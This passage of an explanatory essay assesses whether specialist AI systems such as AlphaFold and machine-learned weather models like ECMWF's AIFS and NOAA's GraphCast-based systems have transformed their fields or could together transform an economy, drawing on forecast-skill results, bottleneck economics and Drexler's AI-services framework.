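Structural biology therefore comes fairly close to the standard, especially in work on proteins without solved relatives. It is a more important domain than professional Go, but only one part of biology. The mix of proteins researchers study has shifted by about five percentage points, which is a real change for biology as a whole but well short of a transformation, and medicine does not meet the standard yet.

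AlphaFold more plausibly counts as a new method of inventing, because biologists have used it to start projects that had been impractical, as well as to finish old ones sooner. In *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, Richardson (2026) nevertheless advises caution about the word "revolution". Richardson suggests that transformative effects will need tools that handle several related tasks and fit closely with other laboratory work, whereas AlphaFold 2 covers only a narrow part of drug development.

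## What has AI weather prediction changed?

Machine-learned models have made weather forecasts moderately more accurate, and they produce them with much less computing power. The main forecasting centres now run these models every day, but still rely on physics-based models to supply their data. Most studies of the value of better forecasts cover forecasting in general, so it is hard to say how much of that value comes from AI.

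### Learning from reconstructed weather

Nobody has a complete record of past weather, because stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere only at certain places and times. Forecasting centres fill the gaps by data assimilation, in which they adjust a short physics-based forecast for the present moment to fit the latest observations. The result, called an analysis, estimates the state of the whole atmosphere at one time. ECMWF has repeated this for past decades to produce a reconstruction called ERA5, which most AI weather models learn from. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that they generally train on about 40 years of it.

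Forty years of weather data contain about 58,000 consecutive six-hour intervals, each of which can serve as a training example. To make a forecast, a model such as GraphCast starts from the latest analysis of the atmosphere and uses each six-hour prediction as input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

Errors build up because every step after the first starts from a slightly wrong state. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The model moves in 24-hour steps, so it needs a quarter as many as a model with six-hour steps. From the second week to the sixth, it is about as skilful as the physics-based system.

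*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI model at NOAA, the US weather agency, as an "emulator" of the agency's physics-based model. The word is slightly misleading, because a pure imitation could hardly outperform the original. These networks learn to reproduce a sequence of analyses, which are estimates of the state of the atmosphere corrected by observations, so they learn what the weather did next and not just what a physics-based model would have predicted.

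Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast showed that AI weather prediction worked, and ECMWF began running models of this kind experimentally in 2023. Both Pangu-Weather and GraphCast are now mostly of historical interest, because Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain and Google DeepMind has replaced GraphCast with models that estimate probabilities.

### Why average error blurs a forecast

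Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, bringing 20 mm of rain, or to miss it completely. If the forecast is f millimetres, the expected squared error is

½(20 − f)² + ½f² = (f − 10)² + 100

The expected squared error is smallest when the forecast f is 10 mm, so a network trained on squared error learns to predict 10 mm, which won't fall in either case. On a map, the same training spreads a storm thinly over all the places it might go and weakens its strongest winds. The blurring gets worse in forecasts further ahead, as the uncertainty grows.

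Forecasters deal with uncertainty by using an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one way the weather could develop. A common score for ensembles is

average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

where y is what happened, and x and x′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. Lower is better. The first part penalises forecasts for being far from the truth, while the second gives credit for variety. For the town, the scores are:

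| Ensemble | Score if the storm hits | Score if it misses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast gives 10 mm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Every forecast gives 20 mm | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Half give 20 mm and half give none | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ensemble that contains both realistic outcomes scores best, so training on a score like this pushes a network towards forecasts that are each sharp but differ from one another.

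Blurring also affects how to read the accuracy figures for single forecasts, because it can lower the average error. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the second version of ECMWF's single-forecast model smooths the weather less than the first and so has slightly worse average errors, but they consider it more useful.

### Results at ECMWF and NOAA

ECMWF has run its AI model, AIFS, since February 2025 and added an ensemble version on 1 July that year. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the ensemble has the same advantage over its physics-based counterpart as the single forecast, with errors typically 5 to 15% lower for most variables. Since the ensemble shares the advantage, blurring can't explain all of it. Precipitation forecasts are about 10% better, a gain of half a day to a day, so at best a four-day AI forecast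 of rain is about as good as a three-day physics-based one.

Physics-based forecasting has also been improving. An upgrade in November 2024 improved ECMWF's medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent, and it improved the ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other upgrade since 2011. The gain from AI is therefore perhaps equal to that from two or three unusually good upgrades at once.

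AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model does, but it tends to underestimate their strength. It also shows less detail because its grid points are 31 km apart, compared with 9 km in the physics-based model.

An outside comparison, *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right* (Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma, 2026), also found AIFS more skilful than three physics-based systems at forecasting temperature, rain and wind at every range from one to ten days. It compared all the models on a one-degree grid, roughly 100 km, so it did not measure skill at finer detail. It also found that the rainfall AIFS predicts varies less from day to day as the forecast goes further ahead, as one would expect from blurring.

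NOAA put three AI-based systems into operation in December 2025. It built them by training GraphCast further on its own analyses, so that model survives in a modified form. The agency's release, reprinted in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, gives these results:

| System | Computing needed, relative to the physics-based equivalent | Forecast skill |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI forecast | 0.3% | Better for many large-scale features and for cyclone tracks; worse for cyclone intensity |
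| AI ensemble of 31 forecasts | 9% | Comparable, or 18 to 24 hours better |
| Hybrid of 31 AI and 31 physics-based forecasts | Needs both ensembles | Better than either ensemble alone on most measures |

The release gives both descriptions of the AI ensemble's skill without reconciling them, so the claim of an extra 18 to 24 hours calls for some caution. The savings in computing are much clearer. A single 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes, though the 0.3% figure covers only running the forecast, not training the network or preparing the analysis.

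It makes sense that the hybrid does best. If AI and physics-based models tend to make different errors, a mixture of the two will represent the uncertainty better than 62 forecasts from either one.

AI models' weakness at predicting cyclone intensity may not last. *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's cyclone model predicts track, intensity and wind structure about a day further ahead than other leading models, based on storms from 2023 and 2024. DeepMind trained the model on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on global weather. The company compares the gain to a decade of ordinary progress, and says the model helped the US National Hurricane Center forecast the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa in 2025. The model uses data on a 28 km grid, which many meteorologists would have thought too coarse for such forecasts, and its developers can't yet fully explain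 why it works so well.

### An upgrade that made AI forecasts worse

AI weather models depend on physics-based models for both the ERA5 data they learn from and the analysis that starts each forecast. ECMWF tested the second dependence from 21 January to 20 March 2026, when it was about to upgrade its physics-based model. Its researchers started several AI models from the upgraded system's analyses and compared the results with forecasts started from the old system's analyses.

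The upgrade improved the physics-based forecasts, but none of the AI models benefited overall. Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet performed about as well as before, while GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS got worse. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues explain that developers had given those three extra training on recent ECMWF analyses. This normally improves forecasts but ties a model more closely to the system that produced the analyses. GraphCast's forecasts, for example, became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the upgrade changed how ECMWF represents sea ice.

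*Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that the first version of AIFS had up to 20% more error in near-surface temperature with the new analyses. ECMWF then added five months of trial data from the upgraded system to AIFS's training. This removed most of the extra error, but some remained in the Arctic, where the trial data included little winter weather.

ECMWF stopped running the four external models when the upgrade took effect in May 2026. The models had become outdated, and the German, Canadian and US weather services were by then publishing forecasts from newer AI models. The shutdown shows that an AI model needs maintenance whenever the physics-based system it depends on changes, even if the change is an improvement.

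AI models' dependence on past data causes another problem when conditions are unlike anything in the record. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, describes a project that tests AI atmosphere models by making the oceans uniformly warmer. The models gave very different and mostly unreliable answers. One reason is that tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network that has learned this pattern will respond too little to a sudden change. Gavin concludes that such models can't yet replace physics-based ones for studying the climate.

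### Forecasting straight from observations

Researchers are trying to remove AI forecasting's dependence on physics-based models altogether. ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP system learns from raw observations, with no reconstructed weather in its training and no analysis to start from. *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compares it with the physics-based model at the same resolution for June 2022. Outside the tropics, the two were about equally accurate in the upper air for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics-based model was better.

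Near the ground, AI-DOP did better. Its temperature error started at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the physics-based model, and its temperature forecasts stayed more accurate for about four days. Its wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days. The comparison probably favors AI-DOP somewhat, because it trains on the same kinds of measurements that the researchers used to score it. Boucher and colleagues also found larger errors in winter, which they believe is partly because the training data lack snow observations.

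By November 2026 a prototype was running daily on live data, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). It can produce a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving, and in principle could do so every half hour. The prototype still uses only some of the available observations, and ECMWF hasn't made it an operational service.

*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (Google, 2026) describes a model that uses live satellite images and trains on weather station readings, which lets it issue a new forecast every hour and show surface temperature on a 5 km grid. It still takes in conventional analyses. The best global models therefore still depend on physics-based systems, though less than they used to.

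### What a better forecast is worth

Better forecasts save money and lives. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024), Molina and Rudik studied 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. When a forecast put the wind speed 10 metres per second too low, damage in the affected county was about $220 million higher than with a perfect forecast. They estimate that forecast improvements since 2007 cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm.

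None of that was due to operational AI models, because the data end before any existed, but the figure gives a rough idea of what AI might add. If 15 years of progress was worth $2 billion per hurricane, and Google DeepMind's cyclone model provides the equivalent of another ten years of progress, the model would be worth about $1.3 billion per hurricane. This assumes that further improvements are worth as much as earlier ones, and that emergency managers and households act on them.

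*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) estimates that making everyday US temperature forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. If the benefit scales proportionally, a 10% improvement would save about 440. This is only a rough guide to the value of AI, because ECMWF's gains of 5 to 15% are measured against its own physics-based model, while US forecasters already combine several models and correct them by hand.

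Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026) describes a projection that better forecasts could reduce annual US heat deaths by 18% by 2100, or by about 25% if accuracy improves faster. The projection draws on the expectations of professional forecasters, who think AI will contribute a great deal. But US forecasts have improved at a fairly steady rate since 1955, almost all of that time without AI. Some of the projected benefit would presumably come anyway, and only the rest should count as an effect of AI.

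*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank working paper, estimates how much ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model, AIFS, would each be worth to cities facing weather hazards. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model catches more dangerous events while AIFS gives fewer false alarms, so which is worth more depends on how much protection costs.

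Suppose a city has ten floods, and each causes $100,000 of damage unless the city prepares. Suppose also that a physics-based model gives 21 warnings, nine of them correct, and an AI model gives 11, seven of them correct.

| Cost of preparing once | Total cost with the physics-based model | Total cost with the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $205,000 | $355,000 |
| $40,000 | $940,000 | $740,000 |

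Missed floods account for most of the total cost when preparing is cheap, but when it is expensive, false alarms cost more than catching the extra floods saves. A model with lower average errors can therefore be worth less to a particular user, and ECMWF's figure of 5 to 15% can't be converted directly into money.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

The largest documented use of AI forecasts by people outside the weather services was in India in 2025. The agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers text messages giving the probability that the monsoon rains would reach their area in the coming weeks. A farmer who plants after a first burst of rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. India's weather service publishes an early forecast of when the monsoon will reach the southern state of Kerala, but that date is little help in predicting when the rains will start elsewhere.

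*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) applied a demanding test to the system's forecasts, which had to be better than what a sensible farmer would already expect from past years and from whether the rains had started. In one region, historical dates alone give a 9% chance of the monsoon arriving in the week after 26 June. The chance rises to 42% if the monsoon hasn't arrived by the 26th, which a farmer would know.

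The AI models alone failed this test at longer ranges. The researchers then combined two of them, AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, with the historical statistics, giving the AI forecasts more weight at ranges where they were more reliable. For 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast was about 15% better than the farmer's expectation one week ahead, and still slightly better at four weeks. In 2025 it correctly predicted that the monsoon would stall, and the stall lasted almost three weeks. These results aren't due to AI alone, since the combined forecast needed the rainfall records and NeuralGCM contains a physics-based component.

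The forecasts seem to have influenced farmers. In a telephone survey in two states, 31 to 52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions, mainly when they sowed and how they prepared their land, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are better evidence of a forecast's value than one year's harvest. A cautious farmer might respond to an accurate forecast by buying drought-resistant seed, which lowers expected yield but protects against disaster. But a survey like this doesn't show how many farmers would have changed their plans anyway, or how much they gained.

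The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* quotes an estimate by the economist Michael Kremer that such forecasts probably generate more than $100 for farmers per dollar the government spends. Kremer co-directs the initiative that developed the forecasts. His figure is a projection, but an earlier experiment in the state of Telangana found that farmers who received a monsoon forecast a month ahead saved money and avoided losses. This is evidence that early forecasts are valuable, whether or not AI produces them.

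### Has AI narrowly transformed weather forecasting?

Weather forecasting is a much better candidate for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow level than professional Go, because so many industries rely on it. Forecasters have also adopted AI quickly. In 2023 ECMWF was running AI models as an experiment, and by the end of 2025 both ECMWF and NOAA were using their own in daily operations.

The change is not yet practically irreversible, because ECMWF could still fall back on its physics-based model, though it would lose up to a day of useful warning about rain. Its AI model, AIFS, still needs the physics-based system to produce the analysis it starts from. ECMWF (2026) expects the two to keep developing together, and NOAA gets its best results by combining AI and physics-based models.

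Giving up AI forecasting might be harder for countries that could never afford to run weather models on supercomputers. ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) describes software that runs AI forecasts on machines similar to desktop computers, and Malawi's weather service is taking part in a pilot project to adapt such tools. A service like that has no supercomputer model of its own to return to. But it could still use forecasts from the large centres, and a pilot project is too small to count as a transformation.

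AI weather models therefore have the potential the definition requires, but their effects so far fall short of that potential. That could change if systems like AI-DOP became accurate enough for the large centres to stop maintaining their physics-based models. The specialists who understand the old code would move on to other work, and rebuilding the models could take many years.

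## Can many single-task systems together transform an economy?

Many specialist AI systems might together transform an economy even if each stayed narrow, just as thousands of kinds of machine that each do one job together keep modern economies running. No Go program, protein predictor or weather model has come close to transforming an economy alone.

### An economy of AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler develops this idea at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes AI as an expanding set of services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. In the end state, which he calls comprehensive AI services, existing systems can together do any task a customer asks for, or build a new system that does it.

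The ability to build new systems is the most important part of the argument. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can also gradually automate AI research, which consists of such tasks. When he wrote, narrow programs were already searching for better network designs and training procedures. He expected people to keep supplying the fundamental ideas for some time, but thought narrow tools could greatly speed up testing them. Faster AI research would then produce more services, including better tools for AI research, without any single system having to do everything or rewrite itself.

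Drexler also argues that broad abilities normally come from coordinating narrow ones. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations, and it gets them from different people because these subjects have little in common. He points to the same pattern inside a translation network from 2017. One component sent each sentence fragment to a few of several thousand small networks, which developed specialities during training without anyone assigning them.

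Economic history gives the argument some support. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87% of American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no further tasks. The estimate is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms automated and when, a step Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". Still, many of the machines involved, such as combine harvesters and welding robots, were specialists, so specialist machines can clearly have a large combined effect. The resulting productivity growth was about 1.2% a year, which is steady progress but not on the scale of an industrial revolution.

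### Deep learning as a research tool

Specialist AI could do more than earlier machines if it speeds up research. Research and development make up only about 3% of the economy, as Benjamin Jones (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, so making them cheaper saves little directly. But a new idea can raise productivity across the economy, and a lasting increase in the supply of ideas would raise growth year after year.

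*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimates how much the performance of deep-learning models improves with more computing power, and how much with more skilled developers. It uses data on 151 models, published between 2012 and 2021, that classify images or locate objects in them. The data cover the computing power each model used and its developers' skill, estimated from their publication records. The results imply that a research team using deep learning should spend 29 to 44% of its budget on computing. In most American science and engineering fields, equipment accounts for only 3 to 20% of research spending.

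This matters for growth because the number of scientists can't grow much faster than the population for long, whereas investors can keep buying more computers. In the model that Besiroglu and colleagues use, ideas grow in the long run at the rate

n × (β + γ) ÷ (1 − β − φ)

Here n is the growth rate of the workforce, β measures how strongly research output responds to equipment, γ how strongly it responds to researchers, and φ how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. Equipment appears in the formula twice because more equipment produces more ideas, which make the economy richer, and a richer economy buys more equipment.

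Besiroglu and colleagues set γ at 0.4 and φ at 0.5. With the workforce growing by 1% a year, the formula gives growth of 0.98% a year if equipment makes up 10% of research spending (β of about 0.044) and 2.2% if it makes up 35% (β of about 0.215). Their preferred estimate is that productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4% a year if all research came to use computing as intensively as computer vision does. American productivity grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1948 to 2021.

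Benjamin Jones calculates that raising growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. He calls AI with this effect "economically meaningful" and reserves "transformative" for AI that makes progress ten times faster, since the industrial revolution raised growth by a factor of 10 to 20.

The estimate's weakness is that it comes from people building vision models, not from biologists or chemists using AI. Computer vision had plenty of labelled images, but data in fields like structural biology are much more expensive. Besiroglu and colleagues reply that deep learning uses similar methods in every field, and that companies will pay for data where the research is valuable enough. That is plausible, but the result depends heavily on whether the rest of science resembles image classification, which alone implies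 growth of 1.6 to 1.8%, or object detection, which implies 3.1 to 3.9%.

In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper that had seemed to offer much more direct evidence, and asked for its withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, released in late 2024 by MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, reported that a company had given more than 1,000 scientists an AI tool for proposing new materials, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Economists and journalists had cited it widely.

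MIT's disavowal means that the 44% figure should be given no weight, including in later estimates that relied on it, but it isn't evidence that such tools fail. The episode also shows how eager people were for a clear result when few existed. In April 2026, Hill and Stein still described the evidence on how AI changes research in practice as "scant", and their study of AlphaFold detected no rise in early drug research.

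### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 20 days, one of which goes on finding the shape of a protein. If an AI system does that step instantly and for free, the project takes 19 days. The team can now finish 20 projects in the time that 19 used to take, or 1.05 times as many. More generally, if a share s of the work becomes free and nothing can replace the rest, output can rise to at most

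1 ÷ (1 − s)

times its old level. That is 1.05 times if 5% of the work becomes free, 2 times at 50%, and 20 times at 95%.

This formula assumes fixed proportions, meaning each project needs one structure and gains nothing from a second. But a team with thousands of free structures might use them to choose better projects and so need fewer experiments. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when proportions are fixed. When it is 1 (unit elasticity) and an input gets cheaper, people use just enough more of it to keep its share of their spending the same.

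With unit elasticity, making a share s of the work λ times more productive multiplies output by λ^s. A thousandfold gain on 5% of the work therefore multiplies output by 1000^0.05, or about 1.41. Each tenfold improvement raises output by about 12%, and output can grow without limit because enough of the abundant input can make up for a shortage of any other.

Benjamin Jones has a single formula that covers these cases and everything between them. If b is 1 minus the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

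(1 − s × (1 − λ^−b))^(−1/b)

When the elasticity is 0.5 and the automated work becomes completely free, this simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 − s)². The assumptions lead to very different results:

| Share of the work affected | Elasticity 0, work becomes free | Elasticity 0.5, work becomes free | Elasticity 1, work becomes 1,000 times more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times | 1.41 times |
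| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 708 times |

Today's specialist systems have a small direct effect under any of these assumptions. The occupations closest to their work receive 0.07% of American wages. If that is the systems' share of all work, making that work free would raise output by 0.07% with fixed proportions. A thousandfold productivity gain in that work would raise output by about 0.5% with unit elasticity. A large effect would require far more systems or a large indirect effect through research.

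### Which assumption fits research?

Benjamin Jones thinks bottlenecks in research are strong. He cites a 2019 study he co-wrote, which found an elasticity below 1 in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it covered, with a median of about 0.5. The study varied the people on a team, not the machines they used, so applying its findings to AI is a reasonable guess.

He also points out that a large statistical problem that would take him a lifetime to solve by hand takes his computer a minute. Economics has not progressed anywhere near that much faster, so other steps in research must be holding it back. He regards AlphaFold as similar because it radically improved a narrow task but does little by itself to speed up drug design as a whole.

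For the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower elasticity of 0.3, partly because of the history of computers. Computing power has become far cheaper and businesses use much more of it, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% more recently. With an elasticity of 1, the share would have stayed the same. It falls when people can't use enough extra computing to offset the lower price, as one would expect if other tasks limit output.

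Besiroglu and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution close to 1 between computing power and researchers. This is probably because they studied computer vision, where a developer can try a thousand designs instead of thinking hard about one, and each trial needs only a computer. Drug developers can't replace a clinical trial with more computing. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) similarly distinguishes software, where AI can run through nearly every stage thousands of times, from drugs and computer chips, which need physical tests. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that if scientists are harder to replace than they assumed, research will depend less on computing than they estimated. Their growth figure would then be too high for fields like drug development.

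Speeding up research tenfold would take a great deal of automation under Benjamin Jones's assumptions. He assumes an elasticity of 0.5, and that machines already account for a third of research spending and do half the tasks. Making all those machines infinitely productive would make progress only 2.25 times faster. If AI could improve only half of them, because the rest are equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times faster.

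Taking over tasks that researchers still do themselves has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable AI took over 25% of those tasks, progress could become at most 4 times faster, but at 90% the limit would be 225 times. To make progress ten times faster, AI would have to take over about half of them, however good it was at each one, and that speedup would apply to only one field of research. Jones expects the economy to have its own bottlenecks, with slow-moving fields limiting the benefits from fast ones.

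### Most of the gain comes at the end

If a process consists of ten equally costly tasks in fixed proportions, and AI makes them free one at a time, output doubles after the first five tasks. It reaches five times its original level after eight tasks and ten times after nine. The ninth task alone therefore doubles output, the same proportional gain as the first five combined.

The effects of single-task systems can therefore accumulate, but the order in which the systems arrive matters a lot. Developers start with the tasks that suit machine learning. Go has a clear score, and protein prediction and weather forecasting had decades of good data. The tasks left until last will tend to lack clean data or an agreed way to tell a good result from a bad one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes a similar division in the work of the economist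 Daron Acemoglu, who separates tasks with an objective test of success from those that need judgement in context.

In research, one of these harder tasks is deciding what to work on. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that computers solve equations quickly, but people still choose which equations to solve and which hypotheses to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

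How soon that will happen is disputed. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, automation continues at its historical pace and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes until the model's income becomes infinite around 2060. The explosion comes only when the last bottlenecks disappear. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists expect much less growth than AI researchers largely because of the weight they put on bottlenecks.

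The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), considers even the faster scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, too slow. The blogger expects growth of at least 30%, because they think automation will come earlier than Charles Jones assumes. If that is right, bottlenecks still limit growth, but the economy gets through the period of slow growth sooner. More systems like AlphaFold probably wouldn't be enough to bring this about, because the tasks causing the bottlenecks lack the data or the score such systems need.

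### Who connects the tools?

Specialist systems also need something to connect them, because predicting a protein's structure, for example, doesn't include deciding how to use the prediction.

Some single-task systems are simple to connect. A power company can feed a wind forecast into the program that schedules its generators, and neither system needs general abilities once engineers have connected them. Drexler proposes a more flexible method for larger collections. Each task and service would have a list of numbers, learned so that similar tasks and services have similar lists, and a request would go to the service with the closest match. Online shops already use this method to choose among billions of products. If no service matched closely enough, the request would go to a system that builds new services.

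Matching requests to single-task systems works best when the request is specific. A request like "Find a treatment for this disease" is much harder to handle, because something has to break it into steps, judge the results and change the plan when a step fails. Drexler's own list of services for an advanced AI developer includes interpreting people's requests, asking for clarification and assessing feedback. A system that could do all this for any customer in any industry would be general-purpose.

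Drexler accepts this, writing in slides for a 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that "automated service development is general intelligence". He denies that general intelligence has to take the form of a single agent with goals of its own. His services don't have to be narrow, either. He suggests that a translation service might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. His argument therefore gives good reason to think that AI could transform an economy without any one system doing everything, but much weaker reason to think that systems like AlphaFold could do so without general ones.

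Language models have since made general abilities easier to include. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fitted well, although the technology had developed very differently from anything he had expected. General models can now call specialist tools themselves. Hassabis expects the deepest breakthroughs to require general systems.

People can connect the specialist tools themselves, as they mostly have with AlphaFold, but then their work becomes the bottleneck. If connecting the tools takes 10% of the original work and the tools do the rest, the same workforce can produce at most ten times as much, assuming each unit of output still needs the same amount of connecting work. The human share may not shrink as the tools improve, because new tools can create new work for people. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's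 example of particle physics, where computers radically improved some important tasks but people still do a large share of the research.

### How fast organisations can change

The calculation for the 20-day project assumed that the team could spend the saved day on the next project. That is easy enough within one team, but across an economy it may require retraining people, moving budgets between departments or rewriting regulations. Until that happens, much of the potential gain is lost.

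Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes of this kind, in people and organisations, than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This distinction roughly separates the tasks that suit specialist systems from those that would be left over.

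Slow organisational change might also explain why AI's gains are hard to see in national statistics. The International Center for Law & Economics describes this as one view among economists and says research has not yet settled which explanation is right.

Specialist systems are often easy to adopt because they fit into an existing process, as AlphaFold did in crystallography and AIFS did at ECMWF. But the other steps in the process remain as slow as before. To get more from the tool, a laboratory or company has to redesign the process around the faster step, as factories eventually did with electric motors, and that takes much longer than installing the tool.

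## Do specialist systems and language models descend from the same work?

Specialist systems could also matter to the economy indirectly, if they supplied the methods behind the general-purpose models now spreading through it. Hassabis, who sees AlphaGo as the start of modern AI, argues most fully that they did. He calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's design, and credits it with laying the foundation for Google DeepMind's most capable general models. He also describes the approach behind Gemini's gold-medal result in mathematics as "inspired by AlphaGo". He thinks combining Gemini's model of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools will be critical for artificial general intelligence.

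This history suits a company that now sells Gemini, because a single line of descent makes years of work on games, proteins and language look like steps in one plan. But Hassabis limits the claim by conceding that the scientific models are "highly specialized". Even in his account, AlphaFold is a tool that Gemini might use rather than an early version of it.

### Three strengths of kinship

Two AI systems can be related in at least three ways, and some are much stronger than others:

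- Common tools: both systems use the same general equipment, such as neural networks, fast chips and standard training methods.
- Direct borrowing: the developers of one system took a specific method from the other, as Watt did when he kept Newcomen's cylinder, piston and beam.
- Dependence: without the earlier system, the later one would not have come, or would have come much later.

Shared tools are weak evidence of descent because nearly everyone in AI uses them. OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* describes a study of about 100,000 AI papers, in which Klinger and colleagues found that the range of topics stopped widening in the mid-2010s as research concentrated on deep learning. This happened partly because chips designed for computer-game graphics made deep learning much easier to use. Without them, other techniques might have become dominant. AlphaGo, GraphCast and ChatGPT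 all needed fast chips and deep learning, but so do photo filters and spam detectors. If sharing these tools were enough to show descent, almost every AI system of the past decade would belong to one family.

### Language models began with translation

The first large language models drew very little on AI research into games. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design for translating between languages. OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next word in huge collections of text, which led to GPT-3 in 2020. This method didn't use self-play, a score for winning or search.

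The transformer relies on attention. For each word, the network scores the relevance of the other words, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to take a weighted average of the information about those words. For the word "it" in "The farmer sold the cow because it was ill", the network might score "cow" at 2, "farmer" at 1 and "sold" at 0 (this example leaves out the other words). The standard formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total. The shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network's new description of "it" comes mostly from "cow".

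In an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Hassabis says that transformers' success with language was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world. He would have preferred to build general AI slowly in a shared research facility, developing specialised systems like AlphaFold along the way, but chatbots changed that.

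This is good evidence that specialist systems and language models descend from separate work, because Hassabis has more reason than almost anyone to stress continuity between them. DeepMind worked on games in order to reach general AI, but the most successful route so far started with translation.

### What the specialists took from language research

The attention calculation works on any collection of items that a network can represent as numbers, not just words, so researchers soon tried it on proteins and the atmosphere.

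Jumper and colleagues took attention and a training method from language research when they built AlphaFold 2. They hid some amino acids in related protein sequences and trained the network to fill them in, as Google had trained its language model BERT to fill in missing words.

Protein language models go further and treat a protein's sequence like a sentence. Meta trained its ESM models to fill in hidden amino acids across millions of sequences. To do this well, a model has to learn which positions tend to change together, and those patterns contain clues to a protein's shape. Meta's researchers could therefore predict a structure from a single sequence, whereas AlphaFold 2 first collects related sequences. The predictions were less accurate than AlphaFold 2's overall but much faster, and in 2022 Meta released more than 600 million of them. The ESM models share a method with models trained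 on text, but they learn from proteins and can't process English.

Despite the similar names, AlphaFold 2 has more in common with BERT in its methods than with AlphaGo. Hassabis started the AlphaFold project as soon as his team returned from AlphaGo's match in Seoul, and he describes the two problems as analogous because in each a network can learn to guide a search through too many possibilities to try them all. But AlphaFold 2 has no tree of options to search and doesn't use reinforcement learning.

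Researchers brought the attention mechanism to weather forecasting partly by way of image recognition, where transformers had been adapted to cut each picture into patches and treat the patches like words. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora similarly divide the atmosphere into blocks, and ECMWF's AIFS also contains a transformer.

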